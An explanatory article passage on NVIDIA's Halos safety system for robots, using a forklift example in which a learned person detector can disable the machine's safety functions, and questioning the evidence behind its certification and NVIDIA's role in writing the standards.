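NVIDIA's most detailed example is an autonomous forklift loading a trailer. The forklift's own sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. Halos adds a learned detector and cameras in the building. If the forklift is inside the trailer and the detector finds nobody in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's safety functions. It switches them back on when a worker enters, or when a monitor finds that the images have become unreliable, for instance because a light has failed.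 Conventional code on an isolated part of the chip makes the decision.

The isolation protects this code from crashes elsewhere on the chip, but the code still depends on the detector. If the detector misses a worker in a clear, ordinary-looking image, the monitor may not raise an alarm, and the forklift's own protection stays off. NVIDIA describes the isolated part as capable of SIL 3. That rating covers hardware failures and the care taken in development. It does not measure how often the detector misses people, and the announcement gives no figure for that.

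The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept, a much earlier step than certifying a finished forklift. NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers have built Halos into their products. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is using the laboratory. An outside agency still issues the final certificate. NVIDIA says it is the convenor for both IEC 61508 and TS 22440, so it helps lead the work on standards that assessors may apply to its own products. Companies often help write standards, but NVIDIA's role is a reason to want independent test results.

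Certifying a perception model is hardest to justify when the model can switch off a working safeguard, as in the trailer example. A detector that only makes a robot slow down earlier needs much less evidence, because the scanner can still stop the robot if the detector misses someone. A driverless car has no equally simple safeguard at full speed, so its maker has to produce evidence about the perception system itself.
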